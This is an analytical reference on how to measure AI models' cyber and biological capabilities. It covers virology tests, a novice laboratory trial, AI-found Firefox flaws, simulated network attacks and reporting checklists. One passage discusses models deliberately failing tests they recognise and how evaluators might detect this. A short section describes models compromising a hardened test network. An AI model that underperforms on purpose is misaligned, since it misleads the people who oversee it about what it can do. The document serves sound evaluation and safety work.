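The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of questions about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent language model called Beam, reports that the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Beam's developers tested it on text alone, so they used the other 107. Human experts scored 21.1% on those 107 questions.

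A model that scores above the experts' 21.1% can answer practical questions that experts usually get wrong. This is evidence of real and potentially dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model is a better virologist. The experts' low score shows that the questions are unusually hard for people, and the gap between models and people might be smaller on routine laboratory problems.

The VCT resembles an isolated-function test because part of the task is already done when the model sees the question. Whoever wrote the question has noticed that something went wrong and picked out the relevant details, and the model knows that there is an answer to find. In a laboratory, a failed experiment can look like a success for days. Somebody also has to choose an approach, whereas the question describes an experiment already under way. No question set can test whether a person could carry out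 the answer by hand.

An evaluator could test the first of these skills by adding descriptions of experiments in which nothing went wrong, the equivalent of patched twins. A model that invented faults in most of them would be a poor guide in practice, even if it explained real faults well.

Leaving out hazardous material makes the test safer to use, but the score then doesn't directly measure the most dangerous knowledge. Beam's developers also used the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which concentrates on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Its subject is closer to the threat, but it is still a test of knowledge. The developers say that the VCT does not measure the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

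### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers have to watch people do laboratory work to learn whether AI helps them do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

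The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core of the process, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
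| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main outcome could easily be due to chance. The difference in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing) was statistically significant only among the regular attenders. Participants with AI also got further on average, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

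Almost nobody finished the core tasks, so the trial had little power to detect a benefit. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. The confidence interval for the main outcome extends to a relative success rate of 2.62, which would mean an increase from 6.6% to about 17%. Even if AI had tripled the odds of completion, a trial of this size would have had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect.

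### What the trial avoids, and what it does not

The trial has no pool of known positives. The researchers assigned access to AI at random, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. Verification bias is not a concern either, because the researchers counted an outcome for all 153 people, treating the 25 who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having finished. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

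A randomised trial can still study the wrong people or the wrong tasks. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or set anything up, which would make the tasks easier than in a real attempt. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks, whereas a determined group might have years. The trial also measures the average effect on ordinary novices, while the danger may come from a few unusually capable or persistent people.

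The age of the models also limits the trial. Most sessions took place before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and all the models used are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

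The contrast with question sets is still informative because the researchers picked these models partly for their high scores on the VCT and similar tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that such tests leave out some of the difficulty of laboratory work, and that novices often don't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer. In the cloning task, for example, the AI group made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

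The participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have solved the problem.

AI helped novices much more when the tasks were done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to several models outperformed novices without them on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using the models to their full potential. The two studies used different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole difference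 to hands-on skill.

### How much of a discovery was the model's?

None of these evaluations tests whether a model can notice something that nobody asked about. Anthropic claimed in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) that Claude had done this when it found an unusual system in DNA data "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Researchers also discovered CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, by noticing odd repeats in bacterial DNA.

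Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes a 21-hour search in which about 950 copies of Claude collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20. One report described a known enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene sits next to a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. Human scientists later showed in the laboratory that the virus copies the repeats into separate pieces of RNA during infection. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and there is no evidence that it edits genes.

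Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work Mestre had stored in a private Claude account. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with the model. Mestre does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took the work, and thinks it more plausible that people had guided the search with far more prior knowledge than "autonomous" implies. Anthropic said in September that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

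The evidence is better for recognition than for search. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues on the Anthropic team cite session transcripts in which Claude read the DNA directly and remarked on the repeats. They argue that this matters because conventional software finds only the features its designers specified in advance, so it can miss unexpected ones. They also traced the behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

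But people had already narrowed the search. Yoon and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases as their test case, knowing bacterial versions of these enzymes often work with partner proteins and pieces of RNA. This still left the agents with a huge amount of data, so the choice was much more like telling a model which part of an operating system to examine than handing it the one vulnerable function. The agents then cut 200,000 enzymes down to 20 reports, and Anthropic says the agents used their own judgement about which candidates looked interesting.

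The outside scientists Recul quotes disagreed about how much credit the agent deserved. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin thought such systems were very good at "grunt work" under expert direction, and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought something had really changed, because an agent had taken a broad instruction and decided what mattered in the data.

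A short prompt can still contain a good deal of expertise, for instance in the choice of enzyme family. To measure how much that choice contributed, Anthropic could give the same general instruction for several enzyme families, including some that its biologists consider unpromising, and report every run. It would also help to know how many searches the team tried before this one, and how many of the other 19 reports described something real and new.

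## When known-positive tests understate capability

Most of the errors described so far make a model look more capable than it is. Known-positive tests can also understate capability, so an evaluator may report that a model lacks an ability it has.

### What a pass and a failure show

To find a flaw in a whole codebase, a model must reach the right code and recognise the flaw there. A test on an isolated function checks only recognition, so passing it doesn't show that the model could complete the whole search. If the model fails even when given the right function, it probably couldn't have found the flaw unaided.

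Suppose that models that can find such flaws in a whole codebase pass the isolated test 95% of the time, and that models without that ability pass it 70% of the time. Suppose also that a fault in the test, such as a broken tool, sometimes makes a model fail regardless of its ability. The table shows what we can infer from each result if we start from a 50% chance that the model can find such flaws in a whole codebase. All the figures are invented.

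| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the wider ability |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, no faults | 1.36 | 58% |
| Failure, no faults | 0.17 | 14% |
| Pass, faults spoil 30% of attempts | 1.36 | 58% |
| Failure, faults spoil 30% of attempts | 0.66 | 40% |

Without faults, a failure is much stronger evidence about a model's capability than a pass. When faults spoil 30% of attempts, a failure lowers the probability that the model is capable only from 50% to 40%. A pass remains equally strong evidence, because these faults never help a model pass.

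The argument also fails if the isolated test omits information the model would have had in a full search. Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026), in *Antaeus*, describe a flaw of this kind in libvirt, a library for managing virtual machines. One function sets how long libvirt waits for a virtual machine to reply, and it lacks a check to reject users with read-only access. Every line in the function is correct. To notice the missing check, a reader must know how libvirt treats read-only users and that comparable functions contain the check. If a model sees this function alone and calls it safe, we learn almost nothing about how it would do with the whole library.

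### Why a capable model might fail

The prompt and the software around a model can greatly affect its score. Armillotta and colleagues collected 35 projects with known flaws in access control or the protection of information. Their system ranks functions by how relevant they look to security, then gives the model each promising function along with the code it calls and a summary of the project's security rules. The system found 20 of the 35 flaws with Opus 4.7 and 14 with GPT-5.4. According to Armillotta and colleagues, general-purpose agents, including one that used the newer Opus 4.8, missed these flaws when run at a similar cost. A test that used only such agents would have badly underestimated Opus 4.7.

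The consulting company Booz Allen had a similar experience when it ranked 18 models on attacks in a live test environment. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, scoring 13 to Claude Mythos's 80. Booz Allen then retested Sonnet 5 with cheap additional software, and the result undercut the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.

Refusals can also look like failures in a final score. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the models refused benchmark tasks at those rates, Astra could score at most 8.5% and Sol at most 41%, however skilled they were, so Astra could look less capable only because it refused more. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a version without safeguards.

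Small budgets have a large effect on search in particular. In CyberGym-E2E, Opus 4.6 did far better at finding and patching flaws once Shi and colleagues removed the cost limit.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out than a refusal or an exhausted budget, which are usually visible in transcripts, because a deliberate mistake can look like an ordinary one. A model that recognised a test might fail on purpose, and well-known published flaws probably make a test easier to recognise. Two checks may help, though neither is conclusive. An evaluator can look for odd patterns, such as a model that fails easy tasks and solves harder ones of the same kind. The evaluator can also train the model briefly on similar tasks, since a sudden jump in its score would suggest that it already had the ability.

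### Real findings counted as errors

Suppose a model submits ten reports on a codebase that contains 6 recorded flaws and 14 unrecorded ones. Three reports match recorded flaws, four describe real but unrecorded flaws, and three are wrong.

| | Counting only recorded flaws | Counting all real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value (precision) | 3/10 = 30% | 7/10 = 70% |
| Sensitivity | 3/6 = 50% | 7/20 = 35% |

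The incomplete record makes the model's reports look less reliable than they are and its search look more thorough than it was. The model found half of the recorded flaws but only 4 of the 14 unrecorded ones, so sensitivity measured on the recorded flaws is too high. If the model had found more than half of the unrecorded flaws, measured sensitivity would have been too low.

If CyberGym-E2E had credited only the recorded flaws, it would have counted two thirds of GPT-5.4's end-to-end successes as failures. The same rule would have rejected the new bugs AISLE found in FreeBSD.

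Public vulnerability records can leave out many flaws. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Firefox 150 fixed 316 internally reported bugs, but only three entries covered them in CVE, the main public list of vulnerabilities. Mozilla has since begun publishing a separate advisory for each memory safety flaw it finds internally. But software companies don't have to list flaws they discover themselves, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) of the Firefox team note in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*.

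Unmatched reports may still be false, so someone has to check them, or at least a random sample, against a standard that fits the claim. Reproducing a problem, for example, doesn't show that it is a vulnerability. Most of the reproducible problems that Anthropic's scanner reported to curl were bugs but not vulnerabilities.

### Flaws that survived for decades

Old flaws in heavily tested software are probably harder to find than typical ones. Suppose a program starts with 500 easy flaws, each with a 30% chance of discovery per year, and 500 hard flaws, each with a 3% chance. After 15 years, about 2 easy flaws and 317 hard ones will remain. A model's score on those survivors would poorly predict its performance on new or neglected software. The flaws that Anthropic chose when it announced Mythos Preview are likely to be mostly hard ones for the same reason, so the low scores that David and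 Gervais measured on them may understate what the models can do on other software.

Mozilla's examples from Firefox include a 15-year-old flaw and a 20-year-old one. A third involved a table with more than 65,535 rows, and years of automated testing with malformed input had missed it.

However, a flaw that is hard to find with one method may be easy to find with another. The input that triggers the table flaw is extremely small and depends on a special rule in HTML. A program that generates inputs at random might almost never produce that input, while a model that has learned the rule might produce it quickly. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla's view that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs Mozilla had seen. Some may have survived because too few such researchers had time to look. A flaw's age is therefore only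 weak evidence that a language model will find it hard to detect.

### Retries and tool limits

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator who ran the test once would most likely have recorded a failure.

If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

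chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 30%, ten attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time.

Even rare successes can matter when attempts are cheap. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on the several hundred runs in which Opus 4.6 produced two working Firefox exploits, or about $2,000 per success. If there were 400 runs, the success rate was 0.5%, and an evaluator who stopped after ten runs would have had a 95% chance of seeing no successes. The exploits worked only in a test environment from which Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences, so they were not complete attacks on Firefox users.

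A few failures therefore don't rule out a high success rate. Three failures in three attempts, the most common result in David and Gervais's test, are compatible at the usual 95% level with a success rate of up to 63% per attempt.

Retries help much less when the same obstacle stops the model every time. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts on a benchmark. If every task has a 10% chance of success, the model will solve about 65% of the tasks when given ten attempts at each. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, it will still solve only 10% with ten attempts. An attacker must also be able to tell which attempt worked, which is easy for an exploit but may be hard for an unconfirmed vulnerability report.

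Tool limits restrict search more than recognition. A model that is given the vulnerable function may need no commands, but one that must search a repository needs many just to find and read the relevant files. Under VLoc Bench's limit of 15 commands, a model could run out before reaching code whose flaw it would have recognised immediately.

### A network with no planted route

AISI avoided several of these problems in Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the network has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building and securing the network with the security company SpecterOps,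 and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the network has separate systems for corporate work, management and research, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that protects individual machines. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without login credentials for it, and had to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research system's main administrator account. Any method of recovering it counted as a success, so AISI didn't need a list of correct answers.

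| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. If AISI had stopped each run after 24 hours, it would have recorded more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures.

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so refusals could not make the models look less capable than they were. The results do not show what someone could do with the public versions.

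The network was also easier to attack than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI plans to test break-ins from outside separately from attacks that start with a foothold. Until it does, the result is much stronger evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from a favourable position than that they can break into one from outside.

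Automated defences were running, but no person or AI system was watching for the attack or responding to it. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which Thesis9 notes gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% on this network, and they don't measure what share of other hardened networks the model could defeat.

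GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. AISI acknowledged that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 34 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, which are based on real systems, compared with 86 for GPT-6 Astra. Its complete failure on Zero Energy therefore doesn't mean that it has no useful ability to attack real systems.

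Over two weeks, AISI staff also worked with several frontier models to look for problems in a staging version of AISI's own cloud research platform. They found several, including a previously unknown error in the settings that let attackers impersonate other users. Because people took part, the search doesn't show what the models could have done alone.

### Firefox before anyone knew the answers

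The work on Firefox began with a known-positive test. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to find published flaws in old versions of the browser, and the model reproduced a high percentage of them. Anthropic couldn't rule out that some of these flaws had been in the model's training data, so it asked the model to look for new ones in the current version.

Over two weeks in early 2026, Anthropic used the model to scan nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. The model reported its first serious memory error after twenty minutes. Mozilla's engineers checked the findings themselves, according to the company's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*.

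| | Number | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports submitted | 112 | |
| Bugs fixed | More than 100 | About 90% or more |
| Accepted as vulnerabilities | 22 | 20% |
| Rated high severity | 14 | 12.5% |

The number of bugs fixed comes from Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). As with curl, the positive predictive value depends heavily on whether any bug counts as a true positive or only a vulnerability. The 20% may also understate how well Anthropic could have sorted the findings, because Mozilla encouraged it to submit everything in bulk, including crashes with no clear effect on security.

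An evaluator who compared the 112 reports with the flaws on record at the time would have measured a positive predictive value of 0%, because all 22 vulnerabilities were new.

The 22 vulnerabilities also understated what Opus 4.6 could do in Firefox. Mozilla later built its own system for directing models through the code and found many more flaws with Opus 4.6. It then switched to Mythos Preview, which found 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150, including 180 that Mozilla rated high severity. Many of these were probably already in the code when Anthropic first scanned it, so the first search must have missed far more flaws than it found.

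Mozilla usually rates a flaw as high severity when a crash shows a dangerous type of memory error, without building an exploit to prove that an attacker could use it. An attacker would normally need to combine several such flaws to take over a computer. The results are therefore strong evidence of an ability to find flaws, but much weaker evidence of an ability to carry out an attack.

### Floors and ceilings

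AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models could probably do more. This is correct for the models' ability on that network, where a bigger budget or better software might have made them faster. But the results could overestimate their success against a real company, because nobody was defending the test network and the router gave the models a head start.

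Fort calls the isolated-function results an upper bound, which is reasonable as far as search is concerned. But an autonomous system could also let a model run code and try again, so a model that missed the OpenBSD flaw in Fort's test might still have found it with such a system.

A single VLoc Bench score contains errors in both directions. The prompt names the type of weakness, which makes the task easier than an open search, while the command limit makes it harder. We have no reason to assume these errors cancel out. Anyone who presents a score as a lower or upper bound therefore has to say what it bounds and explain why no difference between the test and actual use could push the result the other way.

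## What a report of cyber or biological capability should state

Readers can't judge whether a score is a lower or upper bound unless they know how the evaluator chose the test cases, what help the model had and who confirmed its findings. Medical researchers faced the same problem with diagnostic tests, and since 2003 they have had a standard list of what to report.

### What medicine requires

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) is the current version of the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy list, which has 30 items. The table shows the items that matter most for spectrum bias and verification bias, and the percentage of studies in the journal *Radiology* that reported each one before and after the journal made such checklists mandatory in 2016. The percentages come from *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use…* (Stahl, Tietz and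 colleagues, 2023).

| Subject | What authors should state | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Eligibility criteria | 82% | 85% |
| Selection | Whether patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series | 56% | 93% |
| Spectrum | How severe the disease was in those who had it | 90% | 85% |
| Spectrum | What other conditions the people without it had | 59% | 74% |
| Reference standard | How it worked, in enough detail to repeat it | 62% | 63% |
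| Reference standard | Whether the people applying it knew the test result | 26% | 37% |
| Flow | A diagram of what happened to the participants | 38% | 96% |
| Flow | How the researchers handled missing results | 31% | 22% |
| Results | The table of test results against true status | 5% | 11% |
| Sample size | The intended number and the reason for it | 5% | 11% |

A consecutive series includes every eligible patient in order of arrival, so the researchers can't pick out the clear cases.

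The mandate seems to have helped. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy…* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022) reports that studies from 2019 included about 2.2 more of the 29 scored items, on average, than those from 2015. Over the same period, the average rose from 15.1 items to 16.3 in the journal *European Radiology*, which only encouraged authors to use STARD. Neither comparison had a control group, so other changes over those years may explain part of both gains.

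Even in *Radiology*, few studies gave the information a reader needs to correct for verification bias. All 27 studies from 2019 reported estimates of accuracy, but only 3 included the two-by-two table with the full counts behind them, and only 6 explained how they had handled missing results. Gaps like these also make it harder to study bias. Researchers who compared 487 diagnostic studies in 2006 couldn't examine the effect of dropouts or unreadable test results, because fewer than half of the studies reported them.

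The protocol for STARD's extension to AI systems, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, notes that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms was published without AI-specific reporting guidelines. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* also requires a study to state where the data came from, who labelled them, how the developers trained and tested the system, and whether the distribution of the disease in the data matches the one expected among the people the system is for. A benchmark with equal numbers of vulnerable and sound functions would not match any real codebase, and under the same rule its builders would have to say so.

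STARD covers only reporting, so a study can follow it fully and still be badly biased. Reviewers judge bias with a separate tool, QUADAS. The *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form*, from the previous version, includes the questions "Was a case–control design avoided?" and "Did all patients receive a reference standard?" The University of Bristol now recommends QUADAS-3, published in February 2026. Reviewers using it assess the participants, the test itself, the target condition and the analysis. The analysis area replaced one called "Flow and Timing", according to *Quadas-3* (2026).

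Two other changes in QUADAS-3 would suit AI evaluations. Reviewers now begin by describing the ideal trial for their question, so that they can compare each real study with it. They also rate each accuracy estimate rather than the whole study. A cyber evaluation could then receive a good rating for its detection rate on isolated functions and a poor one for its claims about whole codebases.

Early uses of QUADAS-3 suggest that poor selection of participants is still common in medicine. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, a review of a tissue stain for a cancer mutation, rated 20 of 28 estimates at high risk of bias because of how the studies chose participants. In *Meta-Analytic Modeling to Define Decision Thresholds for Cerebrospinal Fluid Heparin-Binding Protein*, on a test for brain infections caught in hospital, 6 of 12 studies were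 at high risk, mainly because they had a two-gate design.

### What existing AI proposals cover

The closest equivalent to STARD for dangerous capabilities is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with comments from 23 outside experts. The first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria for model reports, the documents developers publish about the testing of a new model. The table compares it with the concerns of medical reporting.

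| Question for the evaluator | Does STREAM cover it? |
|---|---|
| What threat does the test relate to? | Yes |
| How did you choose the test items? | Only if you used part of a longer test |
| How hard are the items? | Only whether the published example is typical |
| Who wrote and checked the answer key? | Yes |
| Did human markers know whose answers they were marking? | Yes |
| What prompts, tools and resources did the model have? | Yes |
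| How uncertain is the score, and how many runs is it based on? | Yes |
| How often did the model raise a false alarm? | No |
| How common are true cases in practice? | No |
| Which of the model's results did nobody check? | No |

Most of these gaps are reasonable for a set of exam questions, because every question has an answer and none is equivalent to code without vulnerabilities. A cyber version of STREAM would need criteria that the biological one lacks, because a vulnerability finder can raise false alarms on such code, though McCaslin and colleagues write that extending STREAM to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward.

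McCaslin and colleagues also describe several earlier proposals. By their account, none deals with false alarms or prevalence. "Audit Cards" cover the evaluator's resources and any independent review. A checklist by Paskov and colleagues includes registering the analysis in advance and reporting the computing budget. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist requires disclosure of a benchmark's known limitations.

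Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for three models released in spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 8 were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and 7 were not even partly met by any report. No report included an example question, full details of how the evaluators prompted the model, or a description of the results that would have proved its conclusions wrong. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, but they sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them. The reports came out before STREAM, so they can't be used to judge whether it has improved reporting.

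A small difference in a test can hide progress from one model to the next. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder version that the test's creators recommend, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report alone would have seen no progress between the two models.

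### A proposed checklist

The checklist below is this reference's own proposal. It draws on STARD and STREAM and adds the information readers need to judge false alarms and unchecked results.

| Item | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The claim and its user | What the model can or cannot do, on which targets, and who will act on the answer | One real flaw may be enough for an attacker, while a maintainer has to deal with every report |
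| 2. Choice of positives and negatives | Where each came from, the rules for excluding cases, and how many cases each rule removed | Clear cases and easy controls usually inflate accuracy |
| 3. What the model was told | Every file, hint and description, the answer format, and whether the model knew that a flaw was present | Models do far better when they receive part of the answer |
| 4. Hard negatives | Results on patched twins or other near misses, next to the results on the originals | A flag tells us nothing if the model flags both versions equally often |
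| 5. Results by difficulty | Scores and counts for each level of difficulty | A reader can then estimate the score for a different mix of cases |
| 6. False alarms per unit searched | The number per 1,000 ordinary functions, files or sequences | This largely determines how many reports someone has to check |
| 7. Expected prevalence and predictive value | A plausible range for prevalence, and the positive predictive value at each end | Nobody knows the exact prevalence, but a range may be enough to show that most flags would be wrong |
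| 8. Who checked what | How many flagged and unflagged units people checked, how they chose them, and against what standard | Unchecked units can hide most of the misses |
| 9. Runs, budget and cost per confirmed finding | All runs, including failures, with any limits on time or tools | Too few runs can miss an ability, and the cost of one lucky run understates the cost of the search |

The evaluator should set the difficulty levels before running the model. Otherwise they might be tempted to call a case hard because the model failed on it. They could measure difficulty by how many other functions a reader has to consult to recognise the flaw, or by how long human experts need.

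A claim that a model lacks an ability also needs a threshold set in advance. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a score below 60% is strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting, while a higher score is only minor evidence for it. In general, failing an easy test is more informative than passing it, provided nothing was wrong with the test.

An evaluator who didn't measure something should write "not measured" and narrow the claim accordingly. Few evaluations could fill in all nine items today, and a narrow claim may need only some of them.

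### Matching the design to the claim

No single design can supply all of these numbers with reasonable resources. The sequence below, which is also this reference's proposal, starts with the least demanding test and adds a more demanding one only when the claim requires it.

| Design | Claim it can support | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Known positives with patched twins | The model can tell vulnerable code from repaired code when given both | Whether it could find the vulnerable code |
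| Planted flaws in full systems | The model can search a whole system and find a measured share of the planted flaws | Whether it finds the same share of natural flaws |
| A consecutive series of untouched targets, registered in advance | The model produces a certain number of confirmed findings and false alarms on new targets, at a stated cost | How many flaws it missed |

The patched-twin test is mainly useful for dropping weak models before anyone pays for a search of a whole system.

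In the planted-flaw test, the people who insert the flaws should not run the model, since they could give away the answers in the prompt. They should leave some systems unaltered, so that a system's inclusion in the test doesn't imply that it contains a planted flaw. They could also reintroduce old natural flaws by undoing the fixes. These would be more realistic than invented flaws, but the model might have memorized them in training.

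For the last design, the evaluator publishes a rule for choosing targets before anyone knows what they contain, such as "the next 50 releases of programs on this list". The evaluator also preregisters the model version, the prompt, the budget, the stopping rule and the method of confirming a finding, then reports the result for every target, including those where the model found nothing. AISI's Zero Energy network had no planted route, but it was a single target that AISI had built for the purpose. Testing a series of real releases would show how much results vary between targets.

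The same stages work for some biological claims. A developer of DNA screening software could first test it on dangerous sequences and their harmless near relatives, then hide test sequences among ordinary orders, and finally screen a consecutive series of real orders. A model that troubleshoots experiments could go through similar stages using harmless laboratory work. A claim that the model helps novices complete such work needs a randomised trial instead, because it concerns what people achieve with the model.

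### How many units a test needs

An evaluator who sees no false alarms may be tempted to report a rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent clean units is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean units with no false alarms | Upper limit | 3/n |
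|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

GPT-OSS-120b raised no false alarms in three runs on Fort's patched FreeBSD function, so its false alarm rate on that function could still be as high as 63%. To support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 clean units with no false alarms. With one false alarm, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of clean units, so the evaluator needs about 4,700. With two, the evaluator needs about 6,300.

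These figures assume that the units are independent. Functions from the same project often share a style and a set of authors, so a model that wrongly flags one may wrongly flag others. A standard correction reduces the sample to an effective number of units:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the number of functions taken from each project, and r measures how much more alike the results are within a project than between projects. If r is 0.05 and the 3,000 functions come from 30 projects, with 100 from each, they give only as much information as about 500 independent functions, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%. If they come from 300 projects, with 10 from each, they are equivalent to about 2,100 independent functions, and the limit is about 0.15%. It is therefore better to sample a few functions from each of many projects.

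Measuring sensitivity takes fewer units, but they all have to be positives. If the model finds about 60% of flaws, an evaluator needs about 90 flaws to measure this to within 10 percentage points and about 370 to measure it to within 5. To report sensitivity by difficulty with the same precision, the evaluator needs that many flaws at each level. If one file in 1,000 is faulty, a consecutive series would have to include about 90,000 files to contain 90 faulty ones, and somebody would still have to identify them. Measuring sensitivity therefore takes much less work with planted flaws, though ordinary code is better for measuring false alarms.

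### An invented cyber report

A developer announces that its model "finds 88% of vulnerabilities in open-source software", and a regulator has to decide whether to restrict the model's release. The filled-in checklist shows what the claim is based on.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim and user | The model can find unknown memory errors in open-source C programs; for a regulator |
| 2. Positives and negatives | 200 functions with a published memory error and a public crashing input; flaws spanning several functions excluded. Negatives: the patched twins, plus 3,000 ordinary functions from 30 projects |
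| 3. What the model was told | One function at a time, and that it might or might not contain a flaw |
| 4. Hard negatives | Flagged 176 of the 200 originals (88%) and 60 of the 200 patched twins (30%) |
| 5. Difficulty | Found 98 of 100 simple flaws and 78 of 100 subtle ones |
| 6. False alarms | 60 in the 3,000 ordinary functions, or 20 per 1,000 |
| 7. Prevalence and predictive value | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000 functions faulty; 0.4% to 2% of flags correct |
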